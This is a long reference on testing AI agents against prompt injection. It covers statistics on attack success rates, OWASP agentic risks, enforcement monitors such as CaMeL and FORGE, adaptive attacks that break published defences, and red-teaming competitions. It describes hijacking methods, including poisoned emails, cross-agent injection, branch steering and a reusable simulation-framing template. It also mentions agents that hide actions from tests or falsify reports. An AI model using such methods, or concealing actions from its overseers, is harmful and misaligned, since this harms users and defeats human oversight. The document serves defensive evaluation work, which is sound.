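The shop could use 200 runs to test 200 different emails once each, or 20 emails ten times each. The two plans measure different things. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces the February 2026 report NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the particular questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions that the test samples. Evaluators often report one number without saying which they mean.

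Suppose the shop tests 20 emails ten times each, and 20 of the 200 runs end in an unauthorised refund. The failure rate is 10%. If the shop treats the runs as 200 independent trials, the 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 15%.

A breakdown by email shows that two of the 20 worked in all ten runs and the other 18 never worked. The result is very precise for these 20 emails. But to estimate how often other emails of the same kind would work, the shop has in effect only 20 observations, two of them successful attacks, and the interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Repeating the same emails more times would not narrow it.

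A formula shows why. With m emails and k runs of each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

B/m + W/(mk)

B measures how much the failure rate differs between emails, and W measures how much the result varies between runs of the same email. Repeating the emails reduces only the term containing W. In this example W is zero, so the repetitions did not improve the estimate for new emails. They did show that the failures were consistent, which makes the failures easier to investigate.

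NIST's report recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, a standard statistical method that estimates the ability of each system and the difficulty of each question together. In NIST's tests on 22 language models, the mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but they require more assumptions about the data. They also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, but results varied more between questions in one set and more between repeated answers in the other.

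None of NIST's three benchmarks involves an attacker. Generalized accuracy applies to new questions that resemble those already tested, while an attacker looks for questions that differ from them. The shop can use the method to judge how far to trust its result for emails like those it tested, but not for emails written to defeat the agent.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a related approach to reduce the number of runs. Its model gives each task its own success rate and estimates how those rates are distributed. With five trials per task, its estimates of success over repeated attempts stayed close to a reference based on 80 trials. Modeling the distribution avoids the mistake of raising one average to the 25th power. However, a rare and catastrophic failure may still not occur in five trials.

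### Failures that mean nothing

Some tests fail for reasons unrelated to security, such as a simulated mail server timing out or an LLM judge misreading a harmless reply. If each of 100 tests independently fails this way 1% of the time, the chance of at least one such failure in a build is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A team that sees false failures that often soon stops reading the reports.

A common remedy is to rerun a failed test and block the build only if it fails twice. With the same 100 tests, this reduces the share of builds blocked by spurious failures from 63% to 1%. It also hides real failures, because an attack that works in 10% of runs would succeed twice in a row only 1% of the time.

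The shop should therefore treat technical errors and unsafe runs differently, which it can do because RAMPART labels them separately. It can repeat a run if the mail server timed out, but a run in which the ledger shows an unauthorised refund still counts as unsafe, however rarely that happens. When only a judge has reported a violation, a person can read the trajectory to decide whether it occurred. This is more reliable than repeating the run, because the second run may go differently.

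Technical errors also need their own limit, because RAMPART leaves them out when it calculates the attack success rate. If 40 of 50 runs crash and the other 10 are safe, the reported rate is 0%, based on only 10 runs.

### Matching the threshold to the harm

Industries with long experience of dangerous failures use different thresholds for different kinds of failure. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by a group of Princeton University researchers, gives the example of aircraft systems, which must meet reliability targets that depend on the consequences of a failure. The researchers add that rare catastrophic failures can be harder to accept than frequent harmless ones.

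For the shop, that could lead to the following limits. The figures are assumptions, and another company would choose others.

| Result of an attack | Damage | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts an unauthorised refund and the payment service blocks it | None, but the model obeyed the attacker | Upper bound below 5% |
| The payment service pays an unauthorised refund | Up to $100 each time | Upper bound at or below 1% |
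| The agent sends a customer's record to a stranger | Serious, and nobody can undo it | A rule outside the model prevents it, and no run leaks a record |

Testing can check the first two limits. Suppose the shop sends its agent 300 different poisoned emails, once each. The agent attempts four refunds, and the payment service blocks all of them. The upper bound is about 3% for attempted refunds and 1% for paid refunds, so the agent meets both limits for emails like these.

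Testing can't establish a strict enough limit for the third. If the shop decided that fewer than one in 10,000 attacks may cause a leak, it would need almost 30,000 test attacks without a leak, and would have to repeat them after every change to the model or its instructions. Restricting each database query to the customer concerned and checking that restriction with an ordinary software test takes far less work. The test attacks remain useful for finding unexpected ways around the restriction.

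The likely number of attempts matters too. At a 1% failure rate and $90 per refund, 20 attack emails a month would cost the shop $18 on average, and 2,000 would cost $1,800. The shop can't assume the number will stay low, since instructions for a working attack can spread quickly, as they did for Meta's support assistant.

The threshold also depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. The Princeton University researchers suggest that 90% accuracy may be enough for an agent that assists a person but not for one that acts alone. If a colleague checks every refund, the shop could justify a looser limit on what the agent proposes. This holds only if the colleague actually examines the proposals, which becomes less likely when 99 out of 100 are correct.

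The shop should write down all of these limits before it runs the tests. Otherwise a team that has a launch date to meet and gets a result of 1.4% is likely to justify setting the limit at 1.5%.

### When a fix makes the agent less useful

Suppose the shop adds an instruction to be suspicious of any email that asks for money. The attack success rate falls from 4% to 1%, but the share of ordinary complaints that the agent resolves falls from 90% to 78%. RAMPART's probes, or any set of harmless test cases, would reveal this drop in resolved complaints, while a suite made up only of attacks would show only the lower attack success rate.

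The shop must first check that both changes are real. If it ran 100 ordinary complaints with each version, a fall from 90 to 85 could easily be due to chance, while a fall from 90 to 78 probably isn't. Small changes in a low attack success rate are much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, the shop would need about 1,100 runs of each version, or somewhat fewer if it tests both on the same emails.

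Then it can compare the costs. At 500 complaints a day, the new instruction leaves 60 more for the staff to handle. If 100 attack emails arrive each month, the instruction prevents about three thefts a month, worth $270. On those figures, the instruction costs more than it saves.

The old version is still unacceptable, because the shop can reduce the loss in other ways. The rule limiting refunds to the original card would stop these thefts without making the agent more suspicious of honest customers. SC Media's July 2026 podcast with the OWASP harness's project lead, *Inside the OWASP Agent Security Regression Harness Project*, likewise covered controls around the systems and data an agent uses as well as tests of the agent. If the shop can't use such a rule, it can send only the doubtful cases to a staff member, or take the refund tool away from the agent until it has a better solution.

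The Princeton researchers' results suggest that the agent shouldn't pick out the doubtful cases itself. They tested 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025 and found that most agents couldn't tell which tasks they would get wrong. A fixed criterion, such as the amount or the lack of a delivery record, is safer.

The same study ran each task five times, which shows whether failures recur on the same tasks or vary between runs. The difference matters when a security fix makes an agent refuse too many legitimate requests. If the suspicious agent always refuses complaints about damaged goods, the shop can correct the instruction that causes this. If it refuses a different 12% of complaints each time, rewording is less likely to help, and the shop may need another model or a narrower job for the agent.

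Another reason to include ordinary customer complaints in the security decision is that an agent can pass every hijacking test and still lose the shop money by mistake. In a simulated customer service benchmark, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, without any attacker involved.

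## Which risks can be verified automatically, and which cannot?

The shop can use test emails to estimate how often its agent would pay an unauthorised refund. But it needed a rule outside the model to protect customer records, because no practical number of test emails could show that leaks were rare enough. Attack tests and enforced rules provide evidence of different strengths, and the strongest kind isn't available for many of the ten OWASP risks.

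### Three grades of evidence

The strongest grade is an exact fact, which a program can check completely, such as that the payment service rejects every refund above $100.

A measured attack success rate is weaker because it covers only the attacks that were run. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, protected by the PIGuard guardrail, resisted every attack in a fixed set, but 8.2% of the attacks generated by the benchmark succeeded against the same setup. The rate also depends on the user's task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks in the simulated bank succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent and 13.9% of the time when the user specified everything.

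Other questions need human judgement or human subjects. A person has to decide whether a vague reply amounts to a promise that the shop must keep. Finding out whether an employee would approve a fraudulent refund on the agent's recommendation requires a study with human participants.

The refund theft shows how one incident can raise all three kinds of question. Whether the $100 cap held is an exact fact, and the most certain of the three answers. The cap did hold, but it didn't prevent the theft because the $90 refund was below it. How often the agent obeys such an email is a rate. If the shop had required a colleague to approve the refund, the outcome would have depended on that colleague.

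To check an agent's permissions exactly, a company must know which permissions the agent has. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* reports a survey in which only 21% of executives said they had complete visibility into their agents' permissions, tool use or data access. The other 79% need to take an inventory before they can run such checks.

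### The ten OWASP risks, graded

The classification in this table is this reference's own and does not come from OWASP.

| Entry | Strongest evidence available | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Measured rate | Whether the model obeys planted text depends on the wording, and nobody can list every wording |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Measured rate | The harmful call uses a permitted tool. If somebody can describe the misuse as a forbidden argument, such as a stranger's account number, that part becomes an exact fact |
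| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Mostly exact facts | Systems record the rights behind each credential, and an ordinary test can try them. People must decide which rights the task requires |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Exact facts about versions and known flaws | A scanner can compare each version with a database, but it can't show that an unlisted component is harmless |
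| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Exact facts about the sandbox, a rate for the agent | A test can establish which files and addresses a program in the sandbox can reach. How often an attacker gets the agent to run hostile code is a rate |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Measured rate | A planted note may take effect weeks later, so the result also depends on how long the test continues |
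| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Exact facts about authentication, a rate for content | A tester can send a forged message and check that the other agents reject it. A genuine agent can still pass on a stranger's instructions |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Rate in a simulation | The result depends on how closely the simulated agents, tools and workload match the real ones |
| ASI09 Human–Agent Trust Exploitation | Study of people | The failure is a person's decision |
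| ASI10 Rogue Agents | No accepted test | The entry names no particular forbidden result, and an agent might behave well only during tests |

The table gives exact facts for risks that depend on what the deployment permits, and only a rate for risks that depend on what the model does with a text. The postmark-mcp package shows the limits of exact facts for ASI04. It had fifteen clean releases before the sixteenth stole data. A scanner could have confirmed the version number of all sixteen, and all would have passed a check against known flaws until somebody reported the theft.

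### Putting the rule outside the model

If a company moves a rule from the model's instructions into software that checks every action, it can verify part of the agent's compliance exactly instead of only estimating how often the agent complies. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules that exist only in a prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement. They guide the model but don't guarantee that it will comply.

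The alternative is a reference monitor, used in computer security since the 1970s. The model proposes a tool call, and a separate program allows or blocks it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) gives the classic requirements: every action must pass through the monitor, and the monitor must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. If the shop's monitor meets them and allows refunds only to the original card, no email can produce a refund to another account. The tester no longer has to consider every text that might make the model propose such a refund, because the monitor checks only the proposed call.

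This also makes testing simpler, because the shop can skip the emails and the model and send the attacker's tool call directly to the monitor. *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses this method to simulate a model that an attacker fully controls. In one such test, the shop would request a $90 refund to a stranger's account, which the monitor should refuse every time.

For some rules, a program can check every possible call at once. An SMT solver determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. Suppose the shop edits its refund rules. The solver can search for a refund that the new rules allow and the old ones forbid. If none exists, the edit has given the agent no new rights. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses this check while the agent runs. A language model drafts rules on tool names and arguments for each task and proposes changes as new information arrives. Progent applies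 a change automatically if it only narrows the agent's rights, and otherwise requires approval. In the paper's tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of changes needed approval. *ActGov* (2026) uses a solver before deployment and accepts an updated policy only if the solver finds no way for it to violate any of the stated security conditions.

### CaMeL

A monitor that examines single calls may have no way to tell whether an email inspired them. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, the first author of AgentDojo, and other researchers introduced in 2025, separates the agent's plan from the data it reads. In the shop, it would work like this:

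1. A planning model receives the shop's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that reads a complaint, extracts the order number, looks up the delivery record, refunds the original card if the parcel was late, missing or damaged, and sends a reply.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the order number.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It records where each value came from and checks the shop's policy before each tool call.

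The poisoned email reaches only the model without tools. That model might return the wrong order number, but the email can't add a step to the program.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that model vendors charge for.

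In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised agents. They ran 949 attacks per model and configuration, and CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. For GPT-5.5, the rate was 0.0% both with and without CaMeL. Without CaMeL, this result shows only that GPT-5.5 resisted these 949 attacks, and the researchers warn that stronger ones might succeed. The result with CaMeL is stronger evidence because the design also rules out one type of failure, in which text returned by an agent's tools adds steps to that agent's plan.

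CaMeL reduced usefulness more on a separate benchmark of industrial tasks than in the original test. It lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. One difficulty is that the planning model must write code to process a tool's output before any output exists. The researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results.

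### What enforcement costs

Other systems keep the ordinary agent and check its actions against written rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system that records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action. A FORGE rule can block an email to an outsider if the agent has read both a stranger's text and confidential data, and allow it if the agent has read only one of them. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) built a series of monitors, the strictest of which grants the agent only the rights its current task needs. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (2026) limits payments to a list of approved accounts.

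| System and test | Attack success, without → with enforcement | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE, rules on individual actions; AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| FORGE, stricter rules on data flow; AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.6% | 83.7% → 33.2% |
| Strictest monitor of Aljumaily and colleagues; own 13 tasks, Qwen2.5-7B | 86% → 8% | 99% → 99% |
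| *aiAuthZ*; banking part of AgentDojo, two models from 2026 | 0% → 0% | 100% → 80% |

The rows aren't comparable because the models, tasks and attacks differ. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 are also from 2024. Within each row, the table shows how much the loss of legitimate tasks depends on the rules. FORGE's stricter policy stopped only slightly more attacks than the other one, but it also kept the agent from completing almost half of the tasks it could still do. It blocked important actions whenever the agent had read untrusted text, which a support agent does all day. The loss in the aiAuthZ test came from a single legitimate payment to a new payee.

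Enforcement can also make an agent more useful. Palumbo and colleagues turned the written policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop into FORGE rules. The share of tasks completed correctly, averaged over Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. When FORGE blocked a call, it returned the reason, so the agent could correct its mistake. The rules described what the agent was supposed to do anyway, so following them helped it finish the task. The shop's refund rules also describe what its agent is supposed to do, so enforcing them should reduce the agent's usefulness less than a general ban on acting after reading strangers' emails would.

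In tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, the strictest monitor blocked most of the attacker's actions but left Qwen2.5-7B about as easy to hijack as before. The model still proposed the attacker's action in 84% of attacks, and the monitor let 7.7% through. A company with this deployment could make strong claims about the damage an attack can do, but it would have to admit that the model still fails ASI01 most of the time.

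### Three ways a guarantee can fail

According to Palumbo and colleagues, FORGE guarantees that no action the policy forbids will run, provided that it intercepts every relevant action before the action takes effect and its record of events is accurate. The guarantee does not cover whether the policy is right, whether FORGE intercepts every relevant action, or what an attacker can do with permitted actions.

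**The policy may be wrong.** In the refund theft, the shop's mistake was leaving out a rule about the account. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating plain-language intentions into correct formal rules as an open problem. Palumbo and colleagues let a language model draft the rules, then check that every written requirement has a rule and every rule has a requirement. This check would not have found the shop's mistake, because the written policy lacked the requirement too.

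*ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends testing a policy like any other program, including with mutation tests, which introduce deliberate errors. The shop could delete its rule about the original card and rerun its tests. If none of them fails, the tests don't cover that rule. The paper also recommends having someone else write some of the test scenarios. This is at least as useful, because the author of a policy is likely to overlook the same cases when writing the tests as when writing the policy.

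If policies block too much legitimate work, developers may switch protection off entirely, according to field testing reported in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026). The people who know the business may also be unable to write enforceable rules. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that rules written by end users generally remain text for the model to follow, while software enforces the rules written by developers. A programmer therefore has to turn the shop manager's refund policy into code before it can be enforced.

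**An action may bypass the monitor.** FORGE intercepts calls made through agent frameworks and common web libraries, but it doesn't cover an agent-written program that opens its own network connection. COBRA, the defence in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), filters web requests and MCP calls, so it can't control desktop applications that use neither.

The monitor's code also affects which attacks it stops. Aljumaily and colleagues tried 33 variants of harmful calls, some of which disguised a destination or file path. A simple list of allowed tools let through 27 of them, basic checks on the arguments 18, more careful checks 6, and the strictest monitor 1. The basic and more careful checks performed about equally well against attackers who didn't vary their calls, so an ordinary attack test could have missed the difference.

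Agents that are each secure can also form an insecure system. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The database agent returned the text as data. The coordinating agent had it summarised and included the summary in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the applicants' details to an outside address, even though each agent had kept to its own plan.

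All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL in their benchmark worked this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the weakness is general. If agents can delegate to each other and pass on what their tools return, one tool with untrusted output is enough to break the guarantee for the whole system. They fixed the weakness by sending such data through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. None of the 949 attacks then succeeded against any of the five models. For ASI07, certifying each agent separately therefore provides little evidence that the agents are secure together.

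**An attacker may need only actions that the agent is permitted to take.** When Aljumaily and colleagues ran real models, every attack that got past their strictest monitor made the agent falsify a status report that it was allowed to write. In their simulation, the attacker could also put a phishing link into an email that the agent was allowed to send. Stricter checks on the arguments would not prevent either attack, because the agent is allowed to make both calls and only the content is wrong.

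CaMeL has a related weakness, which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls branch steering. An attacker can't add a step to the plan but can influence which of the planned steps the agent takes, for instance by showing it a fake button. The shop's plan contains a refund for missing parcels. A customer who falsely reports a parcel missing steers the agent into that branch, and if the delivery record is empty, the refund breaks no rule. The shop can limit these losses, for example by allowing each customer one unproven claim per year, but the monitor can't verify whether a customer is telling the truth.

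### Simulations, people and rogue agents

To test for cascading failures, a company has to simulate several agents, their tools and the way errors travel between them, and small assumptions can decide the result. Aljumaily and colleagues built two simulations of the same kinds of defences for a single agent. In one, a persistent attacker eventually defeated every defence that relied on the model or on a detector. In the other, marking untrusted text limited the attacker's success rate to about 22% to 45%, with or without a detector. They then tested real models against fixed attacks. Within ten attempts, the attacks had a 38% chance of beating marking plus a detector on the smaller model, but none succeeded on the larger one. Neither simulation had predicted that difference, and simulating a network of agents requires many more assumptions.

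The shop can still set an exact limit on refund losses from a cascade. If the payment service stops all refunds after $2,000 in a day, the shop can lose no more than that daily, whichever agent made the first mistake.

Human approval is harder to assess. Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful requests at first and becomes less careful with each further request. When this reviewer was the only protection, an attacker in full control of the model got a severe action approved in every run. A reviewer who never tired still approved a severe action in 92.6% of runs, because the attacker could keep asking. Automatically refusing everything after the first request for approval reduced the attacker's success rate against the tiring reviewer from 100% to 17.3%.

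A reviewer who misses one harmful request in ten will probably approve at least one of 25, so a cap on requests helps. But the 90% detection rate is an assumption, and nobody measured a real reviewer. The shop could learn its own rate only by giving its staff false refund requests, mixed with genuine ones and accompanied by the agent's usual confident explanations. If a language model played the colleague, the test would measure how often that model is fooled, rather than the staff.

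Rogue agents are hard to test for automatically because somebody must define the forbidden result in advance. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe the entry as covering misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. After the Replit incident, it is easy to write a test that fails if an agent deletes a production database, but that test would catch only a repeat of the incident. Concealment is even harder to test for, because an agent that hides what it does from its operator may also hide it from a test. The shop can verify its own control over the agent exactly, by checking that it can withdraw all of the agent's credentials at once and that the agent can't edit its permissions or its logs.

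### Gaps in PyRIT

A tool can also produce weaker evidence about a risk than it is possible to obtain. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a joint study with the OWASP AI Exchange, found that Microsoft's attack toolkit was strong at sending attacks, holding adversarial conversations, scoring the answers and keeping records, but had gaps in its coverage of the agent's actions.

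| Needed to test an agent | What the study found in PyRIT |
|---|---|
| Detect misuse of a tool | Partial: it evaluates what the model writes about using a tool, but can't observe the call |
| Track the agent's internal state, such as its memory and permissions | Not supported |
| Test several agents working together | Not supported: it attacks one target at a time |
| Detect gradual changes in behaviour | Partial: it can hold long conversations, but has no built-in detection of drift |

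The study puts PyRIT's coverage at more than 95% for core attack testing, 80% for testing how a model responds to agent-related attacks, and 40% for validating the agent as a system. These figures look like the assessors' estimates, so their order is more informative than the exact percentages.

The study's test plan shows how the gaps affect a result. It proposes 20 single-message prompts for tool misuse and 20 for memory poisoning, and uses a language model to judge whether each reply is a refusal. The memory prompts only claim that the model received some permission earlier. Nothing is planted in stored memory and then tested in a later session, so the prompts test persuasion more than ASI06. In the sample output for tool misuse, the model refuses 19 of the 20 requests and gives one unclear answer, for an exploit success rate of 0%. Even if all 20 had been clear refusals, the true rate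 could be as high as 14%. A refusal in the reply also wouldn't show that an agent with real tools had made no tool call.

The Cloud Security Alliance recommends connecting PyRIT to simulated environments or to the agent's records of its actions. RAMPART already does part of this by examining the tool calls its adapter returns.

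## What does a passed test say about an attacker who adapts?

The Cloud Security Alliance's test plan contains 20 prepared prompts for each risk, but a real attacker whose prompt fails will write a different one. The shop's release test of 300 prepared emails has the same weakness. An adaptive attack is one that somebody develops against a particular system and its defences. Adaptive attacks often succeed where prepared ones fail, so a pass is hard to interpret without knowing who attacked and how hard they tried.

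### How a fixed test loses its value

Most attacks in a fixed test are older than the model being tested and were written to beat earlier models. Once the test is public, developers can tune their systems to it, deliberately or not. They may train a model on the published attacks or similar ones, or compare several versions and keep the one with the best score.

Keeping the version that scores best is enough to make the test understate its failure rate. Suppose the shop writes ten versions of its agent's instructions, each with a true failure rate of 2% on attack emails, and runs all ten on the same 300 emails. The average version pays six refunds, but by chance the best of the ten will typically pay only about three. The shop would release that version with a reported failure rate of 1%, although it is no safer than the others. It could avoid this by setting some emails aside for a final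 test of the chosen version.

Those emails would still resemble attacks somebody has already thought of. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that defences can easily overfit to a fixed set of attacks because such sets are so limited, and that real attacks will always differ from those in the set. They found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

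### CAISI's attacks on held-out tasks

CAISI measured the difference in an experiment published in January 2025. Anthropic's October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than the earlier version did. A tester who tried only those attacks would have reported a clear improvement.

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then had red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, write attacks for the new version. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and tested them on the rest. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

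The new attacks succeeded on the held-out tasks, so they probably do not depend on peculiarities of the tasks the team practised on. They also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which the team had not used to develop them. Someone who wants to rob the shop could therefore practise on their own agent that uses the same model, without knowing much about the shop's setup.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now two years old, and neither percentage describes a current model. The upgraded version may well have been harder to break than the older one, but the experiment can't confirm this because CAISI did not report how the older version fared against attacks written specifically for it.

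### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences protect against hijacking and others against jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce content its developer prohibits. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

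Every automated attack repeatedly generates a batch of texts, scores how close each comes to the harmful result, and uses the best to update how it writes the next batch. The researchers picked the method they thought most likely to beat each defence. The table shows their results for some of the defences against hijacking.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
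| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector looks for attacks | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector looks for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and checks whether it makes the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

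AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

These attackers had advantages that a stranger emailing the shop would lack: large computing resources and, when attacking detectors, the detector's confidence score after every attempt. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. *AutoPI* (2026) cites a test in which attackers with even more access, who could see inside the model, had similar success, breaking each of the eight agent defences tested more than 50% of the time.

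All 12 defences try to stop the model from obeying hostile text, or to detect the text or its effects. None limits what the agent is allowed to do, so the results don't apply to rules enforced outside the model, such as one that allows refunds only to the original card.

### Two public competitions

A competition brings in more attackers than most companies could hire. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run two large competitions in attacking AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, which CAISI helped to analyse.

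| | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
| Held | March–April 2025 | Late 2025, results published March 2026 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 60,000 | 8,648 |
| The attacker writes | Chat messages or hidden instructions | Hidden instructions only |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

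In the first competition, participants got every model to violate its rules in every scenario. Hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and chat messages in 5.7%. In ASEval's tests on OpenClaw, chat messages succeeded more often than hidden instructions, so neither route is always more dangerous.

The organisers turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark. In 2025, most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts, including two that had not been in the competition. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had replaced the benchmark by the summer of 2026 because its Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. Their scores alone don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to attacks the developers had never seen.

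In the second competition, participants saw the conversation up to the point where the agent reads outside data. They wrote the hostile part of that data and watched what the agent did. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if code confirmed the harmful action and an LLM judge found that the agent's reply hid it from the user. Vendors switched off any filters outside the model, so the competition tested models rather than complete deployments.

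Attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.8% against Kimi K2, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. The attempts include drafts that participants never submitted for judging, which lowers all of these rates. Even Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results. For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants did not seem to be running out of ideas when the competition ended.

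Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, to see whether an attack that beat one would beat another.

| Model the attack first beat | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not applicable | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

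Attacks that beat a robust model usually work on weaker ones too, but attacks that beat weak models rarely work on robust ones. The researchers suggest that beating a well-trained model requires exploiting a more basic weakness in how language models follow instructions. They also note that participants could reuse a successful attack on other models during the competition, which may make attacks seem more transferable than they are. Only 44 of the replayed attacks came from Opus 4.5.

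The first competition showed the same pattern, and also that models from one developer tend to share weaknesses. If the shop replaces its model with a cheaper one from the same family, attacks that worked on the old model are likely to work on the new one.

One participant in the second competition wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the situation to the model as a simulation. Together, the attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker with such a template can adapt it to a new target by changing a few words.

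The organisers published the second competition's test environment but withheld most of the attacks to keep attackers from copying the results. They released only 95, all of which had beaten Qwen and none of which worked on any closed model tested. If the shop's agent uses a leading closed model, it should pass all 95, and the shop would learn almost nothing from that.

### Hijacking rates in 2026

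Newer models resist these attacks much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. The benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, according to TechFeed.

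| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

OpenAI reports better results for GPT-5.6 in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). It replayed human attacks from Gray Swan's second competition, and none really worked. New attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded less than 4% of the time on average. This rate is compatible with Anthropic's 20%, because an attack that works in 1.5% of independent attempts has a 20% chance of working at least once in 15.

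The result for the replayed attacks is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's figure. The two companies may have used different attacks, since the competition's organisers gave each participating developer only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. A developer can also train on the attacks it receives, in which case replaying them shows whether the training worked, but not how the model would handle a new attack.

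The rates also depend on the safeguards around the model. In Anthropic's tests of a browser agent against an adaptive attacker, reported by VentureBeat, 31.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 with reasoning on succeeded without additional safeguards, and 0.5% succeeded with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attempts succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of browser tasks, the 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2.3%, and it would apply only to attackers as capable as Anthropic's.

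A model that resists an attack in a single message may still fail when the attack continues over several turns. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models with both kinds of attack. GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from 2.74% with single messages to 24.68% over several turns. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 18.10% to 73.35%, while some other models failed less often over several turns. The shop's agent answers follow-up emails, so a test that sends it one email per customer leaves out much of what an attacker could do.

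### Can automated attackers replace people?

In October 2025, people were still better than automated search at breaking defences. On a selection of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants collectively succeeded every time.

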